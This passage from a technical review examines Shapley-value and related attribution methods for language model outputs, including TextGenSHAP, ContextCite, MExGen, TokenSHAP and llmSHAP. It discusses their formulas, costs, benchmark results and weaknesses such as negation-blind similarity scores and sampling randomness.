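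TextGenSHAP also makes each call faster. A five-token answer normally takes five runs of the decoder, the part of the model that generates text. But a perturbed input often leads to an answer the model has already given. TextGenSHAP stores earlier answers in a tree, where answers that begin the same way share a branch, and checks the whole tree in one decoder run. If the model's most likely tokens match a stored answer to its end, no more runs are needed. Otherwise the model generates its answer token by token, and TextGenSHAP adds it to the tree. This technique, a form of speculative decoding, gives exactly the same answers as ordinary greedy decoding.

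TextGenSHAP also uses Flash Attention, a way to compute attention that makes memory use grow in proportion to the input length instead of its square, so 20,000 tokens can fit on one GPU. For models that encode each passage separately, such as Fusion-in-Decoder, it encodes all passages once and then changes only which ones the decoder can attend to. This second technique doesn't work directly for most current language models, because they process the whole prompt together.

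Enouen and colleagues tested models from the T5 family. With ten passages and 100 orders, ordinary sampling took 12 to 20 hours for one word-level explanation, while TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less. With ten orders, TextGenSHAP cut the time for T5-XXL from about two hours to five minutes. Passage-level explanations for the Fusion-in-Decoder version of T5 took less than ten seconds instead of several minutes.

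### Gains in question answering

Enouen and colleagues used the scores to reorder the retrieved passages. The table shows the area under the recall curve, which is higher when relevant passages appear earlier in the ranking. The questions come from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and from the English part of MIRACL, a retrieval benchmark.

| Passages ranked by | Natural Questions | MIRACL, original labels | MIRACL, extended labels |
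|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 84.23 | 80.18 | 84.53 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 88.53 | 77.33 | 86.43 |
| Banzhaf, 10% | 88.74 | 82.38 | 86.53 |
| Attention weights | 88.35 | 78.27 | 84.30 |

On Natural Questions, all three sets of scores improve the ranking by about the same amount, so most of the gain does not depend on game theory. On MIRACL's original labels, the Shapley–Shubik scores make the ranking worse. Enouen and colleagues blame the labels, which cover only ten passages per question and include mistakes. For example, an annotator marked a passage as irrelevant to "What do Grasshoppers eat?" even though it described grasshoppers as plant-eaters. The extended labels treat a passage as relevant if it contains an answer that T5-XXL found in a passage already marked relevant. These labels may favour the explanations somewhat, because the explanations come from a related model.

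The scores also helped the model answer questions. When it read only its highest-scored passages, the area under its accuracy curve on Natural Questions rose from 50.54 to 52.72. With three candidate answers allowed, TextGenSHAP reached 66.16, compared with 55.19 for a majority vote. These tests show that the scores can be used to find useful passages, but the tests do not measure the scores' faithfulness.

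### ContextCite: a sparse model of a fixed answer

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, returned to a fixed reference output and reduced the number of model calls. Their method scores the sentences of the context:

1. It removes each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. It computes the log-odds of the original response given the remaining sentences. For a long response, these nearly equal the log-probability.
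3. It repeats this 32 to 256 times and fits a linear model to the results with LASSO, a form of regression that favours zero weights.

If yₖ is the log-odds in trial k and sₖᵢ is 1 when sentence i is present and 0 otherwise, LASSO chooses a constant b and scores wᵢ that minimize

(1/2n) Σₖ (yₖ − b − Σᵢ wᵢ sₖᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|,

where n is the number of trials. The second term penalizes large scores and sets many small ones to exactly zero. This suits long documents because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out needs 99 calls.

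The regression weights all random coalitions equally, so ContextCite approximates Banzhaf values, shrunk toward zero. It does not satisfy efficiency, but it predicts the effects of removals well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and on news summaries. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients in a deletion test and in the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of random removals. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) later measured that correlation at 0.87 to 0.97 for Llama 3 8B on the same datasets.

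ContextCite also beat Kernel SHAP in the deletion test, especially when both had few trials. Both methods used LASSO in this comparison but weighted the coalitions differently.

ContextCite can also find malicious instructions hidden in a document. In small tests, it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Removing a whole sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John. The deleted sentence's score then includes the effect of the false statement that John sometimes visits San Francisco.

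A ContextCite explanation takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response. But the trials can run in parallel, and the same trials can be used to explain any statement in the response.

### TokenShapley: a game on a lookup table

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids rerunning the model on altered contexts by building a table with one entry for each token in the context. Each entry holds the token and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text before that token. To explain a token in the response, the method embeds the question and the response so far, then finds the entries with the most similar embeddings. In the experiments, v(S) is 1 if the closest entry in S holds the response token, and 0 otherwise.

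Suppose the response token is "1990" and the table's three entries, from closest to farthest, hold "1990", "1985" and "1990". Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The second entry has a negative score because it blocks the third whenever the first is absent. Computing exact Shapley values for this kind of game doesn't require listing every coalition, and the computation grows linearly with the number of tokens.

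This game does not rerun the language model without the removed token. Taking an entry out of the table leaves the other embeddings unchanged, including those computed from text that contains that token. The scores satisfy efficiency, but they divide the success of the lookup rather than the probability that the model generates "1990".

TokenShapley seems better at finding where an answer appears in the context than at showing what the model relied on. On QuoteSum, where people had marked which passage each key phrase came from, it chose the right passage for 92.5% of Llama 3's examples, compared with 83.9% for a method based on the similarity of hidden states. It did less well in tests that reran the model. On news summaries, removing its top-scored sentences lowered the log-probability of Llama 3's response by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 trials. Trinh and colleagues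 found a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.39 between TokenShapley's predictions and the effects of random removals for Llama 3 8B.

### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and only one of its ten passages contains that fact. The model may give the same answer without that passage because it learned the fact in training. The passage then scores near zero even though it supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this because ContextCite measures which sources cause a statement, rather than which support it.

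Shapley values don't solve the problem, because no coalition removes what the model learned in training. They do divide credit between two passages that contain the same fact, since some coalitions remove both.

TextGenSHAP can err in the opposite direction. Its published pseudocode starts each order from a blank answer instead of the answer the model gives without passages. If the model always answers "Canberra", the first passage in every order gets the credit. With ten passages, each one then scores about 0.1 regardless of its content, and this score is around the lower threshold for examining a passage's words.

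Trinh and colleagues studied the problem by controlling what a model had learned. They took 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and gave each one six passages. Three came from documents they then trained the model on, and three were based on documents they left out of the training. They ran ContextCite, TokenShapley and two other methods on three models, before and after training. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. After training, the scores from the three methods that track the response's probability also shifted lower.

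Trinh and colleagues count these changes as a failure, since a passage supports the answer whether or not the model can produce that answer without it. But a score that measures the effect of removing a passage should change if the trained model relies less on that passage. The score misleads when someone takes a low value to mean that the passage doesn't support the answer.

They also adapted the methods to identify which passages came from the training documents. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This test is hard to interpret because a passage's origin does not show whether the model learned its contents or used them for a particular answer.

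Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, edited the passages instead of removing them. They took a value from the model's answer, usually a date, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

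In 220 cases, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages, yet in 191 of them it adopted the false value from the edited text. In those 191 cases, removing all the unedited passages would have left the value unchanged and made them look irrelevant, even though the passages determined what the model wrote. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier trained to identify the source of an answer likewise attributed 87.1% of answers to the context when memory and context were both sufficient.

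Abbas and colleagues also tested whether ContextCite scores could distinguish claims the model drew from memory from those it drew from the passages. With 64 removals per claim, the scores achieved 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. They argue that removing a passage takes away support for every possible value at once, while putting a false value in the passage forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory.

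### Do the retriever and the generator agree?

The retriever ranks passages by relevance before the generator reads them. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, compared this ranking with the generator's Shapley scores. They gave each of three generators ten passages per question and held the original answer fixed. They then estimated the scores from 100 perturbations, repeating the Kernel SHAP fit to reduce error.

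Depending on the models and dataset, the retriever's top passage fell outside the generator's top three for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions. The passage with the highest Shapley score fell outside the retriever's top three for 15.0% to 83.0%. If the two rankings of ten passages were unrelated, both figures would be about 70%, so the worst combinations show essentially no agreement.

Randl and colleagues describe the first case as "wasted retrieval", in which the generator makes little use of the best passage. The scores alone can't establish this, because the generator may have been able to answer without the passage, or several passages may have shared the credit for the same fact. Both explanations are plausible for PopQA, where disagreement was highest, because its passages came from Wikipedia pages about the entities in the questions.

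On both datasets where Randl and colleagues tested this, agreement was higher when the answer was correct. They suggest using agreement as an indicator of how well a system performs. However, the generator is more likely to answer a question correctly when the retriever easily finds the right passage, so the association doesn't show that better agreement would improve the answers.

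## MExGen: turning a generated text into a number

The strongest case for extending SHAP to free text starts from the fact that the number the Shapley formula needs for each coalition doesn't have to be a probability. It could measure how close a model's output from a perturbed input is to its output from the full input. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) built MExGen on this idea in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. They compared several scalarizers, which turn an output into a number, on news summaries and on answers to questions about a passage.

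In one example, MExGen gave high scores to the phrase "further skeletal remains", which the summary followed closely, and to "M54", the name of a road that the summary called a "motorway". A search for copied words would have found the phrase but missed the link between "M54" and "motorway".

### What counts as the same answer

Let x_S be the input with only the parts in S left in place, f the model, and y the reference output. Most of the scalarizers have the form

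v(S) = s(f(x_S), y),

where f writes a new text from x_S and s measures how similar this text is to y. The exception is the mean log-probability, which is Captum's sum divided by T, the number of tokens in the reference output. Because Shapley values are linear, this divides every score by T and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the earlier example with the reply "No thanks", the score of "Refuse" would be +1.5 instead of +3.

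| Scalarizer | What it computes | When the score is high | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Mean log-probability of the reference tokens | The model is still likely to write the exact reference | Token probabilities |
| Embedding similarity | Cosine of the angle between two vectors, one for each text | The texts are about the same thing | Output text |
| BERTScore | Average similarity between each token and its closest match in the other text | The texts use words with similar meanings in context | Output text |
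| BARTScore | Mean log-probability that a second model writes the reference after reading the new text | The second model could produce the reference from the new text | Output text |
| Entailment | Log-odds that one text implies the other, according to a model trained on sentence pairs | The texts make the same claims | Output text |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested SUMM, a method closely related to BARTScore. It is based on their understanding of the SHAP library's fallback for models that return only text.

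If a deletion turns "No thanks" into "No thank you", the four text-based scalarizers should change little, although the log-probability can fall sharply. But they don't reflect any fall in probability that leaves the text unchanged.

Similarity scores can also miss a reversal of meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual notion of text similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) says that BERTScore would probably rate the Czech sentences for "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" as highly similar. If hiding a sentence of an article reversed the claim in its summary, an explanation based on such a score could rate that sentence as unimportant.

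An entailment score suits this case better, since neither sentence about Jan implies the other. But "Police found remains near a motorway" implies "Police found remains", and not the reverse, so testing only one direction could count a vaguer summary as the same answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore test both directions and take the geometric mean of the two probabilities. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3.

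Any of these scalarizers gives one number per coalition if the model always writes the same text from the same input. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ensured this with greedy decoding; random sampling would make v(S) vary from run to run. With v(S) fixed, exact Shapley values would have all four guarantees. For example, if the output without the article had a similarity of 0.3 to the reference, the scores would sum to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The guarantees apply to the scalarizer's number, not to the meaning of the summary, so if the scalarizer ignores negation, the Shapley values will too.

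### From sentences to phrases

An article of 20 sentences might contain 160 phrases, and scoring all of them would take many model calls. MExGen therefore works from coarse units to fine ones:

1. It splits the input into sentences, or into paragraphs or documents if the input is very long. The user can exclude parts such as the instructions or the question.
2. It drops units from the input, runs the model on what remains, applies the scalarizer, and gives each unit an attribution score.
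3. It rescales the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1, then selects the units that pass a threshold and are among the top k.
4. It splits the selected units into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and scores all the units again.

MExGen finds phrases by parsing each sentence into a dependency tree and cutting the tree into branches of up to ten words. It then merges short fragments with their neighbours, so that "to" stays with "the store".

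In the experiments with DistilBART, a small summarization model, one of the attribution algorithms used ten perturbations per unit. At that rate, scoring the 20 sentences would take 200 model calls. Splitting three of them into eight phrases each would then leave 17 sentences and 24 phrases to score, which would take another 410 calls. The total is 610, compared with 1,600 for scoring all 160 phrases directly.

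This saving depends on the first round finding the right sentences. For the larger models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used leave-one-out to choose them. When two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out can score both near zero, and MExGen may then split neither. The selection also favours high positive scores, so a sentence that pushed strongly against the reference output is unlikely to be chosen.

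### L-SHAP and C-LIME

MExGen can use leave-one-out, L-SHAP or C-LIME as its attribution algorithm. In all three, the number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of units.

L-SHAP adapts a method that Chen, Song and colleagues developed for classifiers in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018). They reasoned that a word interacts mostly with its neighbours. In "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks", for example, the importance of "not" depends mainly on "heartwarming" and "entertaining". They proved that considering only neighbouring words causes little error if a word carries almost no information about distant words once its neighbours are known, whether or not the label is also known. This condition is doubtful for news articles, which often repeat names and facts several paragraphs apart.

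The 2018 method hides everything outside the neighbourhood. MExGen instead leaves the distant units in place, which keeps the perturbed text close to the original. Let D be a set of dropped units and v(−D) the value of the text without them. The score of unit i is

(1/(K + 1)) Σ [ v(−D) − v(−(D ∪ {i})) ] / C(m, |D|),

where the sum runs over every set D of at most K neighbours, and m is the number of neighbours within distance M. For DistilBART, M and K were both 2. A unit with four neighbours then has 11 possible sets D, which give 22 texts, many of which it shares with the units beside it.

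C-LIME fits a linear model to perturbed texts, as LIME does, but it uses 5 or 10 perturbations per unit, whereas LIME by default uses thousands regardless of the text's length. C-LIME also drops at most two or three units at once. The fit groups texts by how many units were dropped, including zero, and gives each group the same total weight.

The invented review "not good film" shows how these limits change the scores. In this example, L-SHAP uses M = 1 and K = 1, and C-LIME fits a linear model with a constant term using all the texts with up to two words dropped.

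| | "not" | "good" | "film" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| L-SHAP | −0.4 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.45 |
| C-LIME | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The change to be explained is −0.3, so neither L-SHAP nor C-LIME satisfies efficiency. For "good", L-SHAP averages the word's effect in the full review, −0.2, with its mean effect when one neighbour is missing, +0.1. It leaves out the effect of "good" on its own, which is +0.4.

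L-SHAP satisfies the null player property and linearity because each score is a fixed weighted sum of the unit's own effects. It does not satisfy symmetry, because two units with the same effects can get different scores if a unit that interacts with both is a neighbour of only one.

C-LIME does not satisfy the null player property. In the review, "film" never changes the output, yet it scores −0.1, because the linear model can only approximate the interaction between "not" and "good" and assigns some of the error to "film". The error from one interacting pair is much smaller in a long text, but it may not be zero. C-LIME still satisfies linearity if it uses the same perturbations for each value function. It also satisfies symmetry when the fit includes every allowed text, but only approximately when the fit uses a random sample.

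These losses come from using a limited number of model calls on texts that resemble the original. MExGen therefore shows that one can adapt perturbation methods to generated text, but not that the adapted scores keep the Shapley guarantees.

### Results in the deletion test

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the units by score per token, removed up to 20% of the tokens in that order, and measured how far the scalarizer's value fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Dividing the area by 20 gives the average drop. XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail are collections of news articles for summarization, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages. The scalarizer was log-probability for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, and SUMM for the other models, whose interface returned only text.

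| Dataset and model | Partition SHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSUM, Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama 3 8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
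| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3 8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

Some of these figures differ from those in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper, which did not include Llama 3. In that version, C-LIME scored 14.7 and Partition SHAP 10.7 for DistilBART on XSUM, and 61.2 and 59.4 for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD. For Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, C-LIME led by 31.7 to 30.7 in 2024, but Partition SHAP leads by 33.2 to 32.1 in the published version. In that published comparison, the MExGen methods still do better for the first 5% of tokens.

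MExGen outperforms Partition SHAP in the other seven comparisons, although Partition SHAP had at least as many model calls. Averaging over coalitions explains little of this lead. In six of the seven comparisons, plain leave-one-out achieves more than 80% of C-LIME's lead over Partition SHAP. The choice of units and the small perturbations probably contribute more.

The test also suits MExGen because it removes a small part of the text, as MExGen does when computing its scores. Partition SHAP hides larger spans, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest may explain why it sometimes catches up with MExGen as more tokens are removed. The SHAP library also replaces hidden text with a placeholder by default, whereas MExGen and the test both delete it.

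A comparison with Captum's version of LIME controls for more of these differences. For DistilBART on XSUM, C-LIME clearly outperformed Captum's LIME when both used the same units, the same number of calls and log-probability as the scalarizer. This is good evidence that small perturbations help predict the effects of small deletions.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked two models to rank the units that had mattered most for their own summaries. For Granite 3.3 8B on XSUM, with log-probability as the scalarizer, the area was 9.5 for the model's ranking and 18.9 for C-LIME. The gap was smaller for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, with BARTScore as the scalarizer. The area there was 13.5 for the model's ranking and 14.1 for C-LIME, and leave-one-out tied with the model's ranking. Current models are considerably stronger than DeepSeek-V3, so the gap may have closed.

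The released code is part of the ICX360 toolkit (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025). By default, it hides a unit of text by deleting it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried replacing hidden units with text predicted by BERT but found no measurable benefit, which is consistent with the mixed results for classifiers.

### Choosing a scalarizer

The choice of scalarizer often changes which parts of the input appear to matter. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores from each pair of scalarizers, for C-LIME explanations of DistilBART on XSUM. A correlation of 1 means that both scalarizers put the parts in the same order.

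| | Embedding similarity | BERTScore | BARTScore | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Embedding similarity | | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| BERTScore | | | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| BARTScore | | | | 0.68 |

Log-probability agreed less with the text-based scalarizers than they did with one another. On SQuAD, with L-SHAP and Flan-T5-Large, its correlations with them were 0.44 to 0.47, while those among the text-based scalarizers were at least 0.77. On XSUM, it differed even from BARTScore, although BARTScore's second model in that experiment was DistilBART, the model being explained. The two scalarizers evidently measure different quantities. Log-probability uses the probability that DistilBART writes a summary from a damaged article, while BARTScore uses the probability that it writes the same summary from another summary.

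The deletion test can't show which ranking is right, because it needs a scalarizer to measure how much the output has changed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran the test with log-probability, BERTScore and SUMM as scalarizers. Explanations generally did best when the test used the same scalarizer that had produced them. Pham and colleagues found the same kind of bias in tests on classifiers.

Comparing across scalarizers is more informative. Explanations based on log-probability did well under all three measures, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it when the probabilities are available. Among the scalarizers that don't need them, BERTScore came closest to it. C-LIME with BERTScore could beat Partition SHAP when log-probability was the measure, which suggests that C-LIME's advantage doesn't depend entirely on using the same scalarizer for the explanation and the test. But none of these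 tests used entailment as the measure, so an explanation that misses reversed claims could do well on all three.

The choice of score therefore has to depend on the question. Someone who wants to know why a model used a particular phrase can use log-probability. Someone checking which sentence supports a claim in a medical summary has more reason to use entailment, provided the entailment model is reliable on medical text. ICX360 also includes CELL, which makes such questions explicit by searching for small changes to a prompt that make the new response, for example, contradict the original or become less preferable.

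### What users thought

In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners from a large technology company compared explanations of DistilBART's summaries. They saw an article, its summary, and two versions of the article with the important parts highlighted. When asked which version better explained how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose the BERTScore version and 35% the log-probability version. When asked which they personally preferred, 64% chose BERTScore and 31% log-probability. The remaining participants considered the two identical.

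Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that having only the output text may lose nothing in some cases. The study supports this for how explanations look to users, but not for faithfulness, as they acknowledge in their limitations. Participants did not see what the model wrote when parts of the article were missing, so they could judge only whether the highlights fitted their own idea of where the summary came from. A faithful explanation could therefore look wrong to them if the model relied on a sentence that seemed irrelevant.

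Participants' impressions of the attribution algorithms did not match the deletion test results. Participants rated C-LIME as more faithful than L-SHAP, although the two performed almost identically in the test on this dataset and model. They did not reliably distinguish C-LIME from Partition SHAP, which had done much worse in the test.

### Can explanations predict other answers?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested MExGen on the idea that a useful explanation of one answer should help someone predict the model's other answers. They used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. GPT-5 mini received the first question, the explained model's answer and an explanation, then predicted that model's answer to the second question. The MExGen explanations used L-SHAP with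 log-probability, and a fixed template turned the scores into a sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
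| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| MExGen's evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The model's own explanation, written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The model's own reasoning, written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Whole sentences helped and single words didn't, which supports MExGen's use of larger units. The choice of sentence also mattered for Llama 3, where the top sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points and a randomly chosen one by 4.5. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, however, the gain from the top sentence fell to 3.9 points.

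The gains may also have come simply from facts in the top sentence, which the predictor otherwise lacked because its prompt did not include the passage. Two questions about one passage may concern the same sentence, especially in SQuAD 2.0, where the unanswerable questions resemble answerable ones. The sentence could then help the predictor answer the second question without revealing anything about how the model works. This explanation fits the results for the models' own reasoning, where one model's reasoning also helped predict another model's answers, often almost as well.

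Hong and Roth's second experiment gives some further support. They trained a small model to imitate each model's answers, with or without the explanations as extra training data, and let it read the passage during the test. Training on top-sentence explanations changed its accuracy by −1.0 points for Llama 3, 0.0 for Mistral and +0.2 for Qwen2.5. Learning from explanations is a different task from reading one before making a prediction, so these results don't rule out a benefit. Repeating the first experiment with the passage in the predictor's prompt would be a more direct check.

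## TokenSHAP and llmSHAP: comparing newly sampled answers

MExGen avoids random variation by using greedy decoding. Chat models usually sample their tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. TokenSHAP and llmSHAP explain such models by generating an answer to each shortened prompt and measuring how similar that answer is to the reference output. A change in similarity may be due to the missing words or to chance.

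### Comparing answers by the words they share

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, made the words of a prompt the players and defined the value function as

v(S) = cos(TF-IDF(r(S)), TF-IDF(r(N))),

where r(S) is the model's answer to the words in S and r(N) is the reference output. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is the word's count in the text, multiplied by a weight that is lower for words found in many texts of some collection. The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when the texts have no word in common. This needs only the output text, so the method works with commercial models that withhold their probabilities.

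Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two answers mean the same thing. Suppose the reference output is "The drug is safe" and a shortened prompt produces "The drug is not safe". The sentences share four words, and their word-count vectors have lengths √4 and √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/(√4 × √5) = 0.89. The paraphrase "This medicine poses no danger" shares no words with the reference and scores 0. A prompt word would therefore seem almost irrelevant if removing it reversed the medical advice, but essential if removing it only changed the phrasing.

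The weights help a little. In a common version of the formula, with the first two sentences as the whole collection, "not" gets a weight of about 1.4 and the shared words get 1. The similarity then falls to 0.82, which is still high. The paraphrase's similarity stays at 0 whatever the weights are. If the collection consists of the answers generated for the explanation, the weights also make v(S) depend on which other coalitions the program happened to sample.

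Horovicz and Goldshmidt suggest looking for value functions that capture meaning better, and later methods mostly use embeddings or BERTScore. These recognize paraphrases but can still miss a negation, as discussed for MExGen's scalarizers.

### An average close to the Banzhaf value

TokenSHAP estimates its scores as follows:

1. It makes every prompt that lacks exactly one word, and adds a random sample of other shortened prompts.
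2. It generates an answer to each and computes the similarity to the reference output.
3. For each word, it averages the similarities of the prompts that contain the word, and subtracts the average for the prompts that don't.
4. It normalizes the scores.

If the program used every possible prompt, step 3 would weight all coalitions equally, as the Banzhaf value does. The Shapley value instead gives the same total weight to each coalition size, so a single very small or very large coalition counts for more than a medium-sized one.

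The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree when words interact at most in pairs, as in "not good film". They differ when an effect depends on three or more words together. Suppose a prompt has three words, and v is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Each word appears in four coalitions, and only one of them has the value 1. The average of v is therefore 1/4 with the word and 0 without it, which gives a Banzhaf score of 1/4. The Shapley value of each word is 1/3. The Banzhaf scores sum to 3/4, less than the total change of 1.

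This kind of game may be common with chat models, which can respond to a fragment by asking what the user meant. The reply then shares few words with the reference output, so v stays near zero until the prompt is almost complete. In an all-or-nothing game with ten words, each word has a Banzhaf score of 1/512 and a Shapley value of 1/10.

Normalization would fix these two examples because all the words have equal scores, but it doesn't work in general. If one of the three words adds 0.4 by itself, and all three together add another 0.6, the Shapley values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The Banzhaf values are 0.55, 0.15 and 0.15, which become about 0.65, 0.18 and 0.18 when divided by their sum.

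The random coalitions in step 1 are also in doubt. Line 7 of the published algorithm sets the number of prompts to

min(n, ⌊(2ⁿ − 1) × r⌋),

where n is the number of words and r is the sampling ratio, the share of all prompts that the user wants to test. A later line fills the places beyond the first n with random coalitions. Since the minimum can never exceed n, there are no such places. This is probably a misprint for the maximum, because Horovicz and Goldshmidt report experiments in which the random coalitions clearly had an effect.

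As printed, the algorithm uses only the n prompts that lack one word. Let dᵢ be the similarity when word i is missing, and D the sum of all these similarities. The score before normalization is

(D − dᵢ)/(n − 1) − dᵢ,

while leave-one-out gives 1 − dᵢ. Both fall as dᵢ rises, so they rank the words identically. The scores themselves can mislead, however. If removing one word of three lowers the similarity to 0.2 and removing either of the others leaves it at 1, leave-one-out gives 0.8, 0 and 0. TokenSHAP gives 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4 before normalization, although the second and third words had no effect in any prompt it tried. The reason is that the average "with" such a word includes the prompt from which the important word is missing.

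Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared sampled scores with what they call the true Shapley values at several sampling ratios. The extra coalitions improved on the one-word deletions only at ratios of about 0.4 or higher. At lower ratios, they were too few to matter or added noise. At a fixed ratio, the number of answers still grows exponentially with prompt length. At 0.4, a ten-word prompt needs about 400 answers, and a twenty-word prompt needs about 420,000.

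Other estimators scale better and estimate actual Shapley values. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (2025) proves finite-sample error bounds for Kernel SHAP and several related methods. More samples would not make TokenSHAP's scores converge to Shapley values, because its average approaches a different quantity.

### Random words in the prompt

The main test of TokenSHAP inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models. A good method should give these words less importance than the original ones. Horovicz and Goldshmidt measured the difference between the two averages:

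| Method | Original words minus inserted words |
|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 |
| Llama 3, asked to rate the words | 0.019 |
| Random scores | 0.017 |

Random scores can't distinguish the two kinds of word, so the difference in score between them should be close to zero. It was 0.017, which indicates how much chance or the set-up of the test contributes. TokenSHAP's lead over random scores is about the same size, at 0.016, and Horovicz and Goldshmidt report no significance test. The comparison also omits leave-one-out, the obvious alternative because it uses the same one-word deletions.

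An inserted word may also change the answer. If a stray "banana" makes the model write about fruit, a faithful method should give the word a high score, which this test would count as a mistake. The paper's abstract also mentions better agreement with human judgments, but neither of its two experiments collected any.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) extended the approach to agents, which are language models that can call external tools. The players are the tools, and the agent answers the same request with different subsets of them available. On API-Bank, a benchmark for tool use, the scores were consistent across runs and separated relevant tools from irrelevant ones. The method suits tools better than words in one respect, because removing a tool leaves the user's request intact.

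### When one prompt has two answers

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how random sampling affects the Shapley guarantees. The formula assumes that v(S) is a fixed number, but it varies randomly when the answer is sampled.

The prompt "Refuse politely" has two players, and their Shapley values are

φ(Refuse) = ½[v(Refuse) − v(∅)] + ½[v(both) − v(politely)],

φ(politely) = ½[v(politely) − v(∅)] + ½[v(both) − v(Refuse)].

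In the sum of these two lines, v(Refuse) and v(politely) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves v(both) − v(∅), which is the efficiency property. The cancellation works only if v(Refuse) is the same number in both lines.

Suppose the program samples a new answer each time it computes a value in the formula. In this invented case, v(∅) is always 0.2, v(politely) is always 0.5 and v(both) is always 1. The answer to "Refuse" alone has a similarity of 0.8 the first time and 0.4 the second. The change to explain is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

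| Value used for "Refuse" alone | Score of "Refuse" | Score of "politely" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, then 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 both times | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 both times | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

With new draws, the sum of the scores is 0.2 too high. Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by caching the first value obtained for each coalition and reusing it. Caching also reduces the number of model calls. With ten parts, the formula uses 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 values, but there are only 1,024 different coalitions.

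Both cached rows satisfy efficiency, but a different word scores higher in each. Caching makes the scores consistent with one set of draws, and another set could reverse the ranking. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching may make the model seem less random to users than it is.

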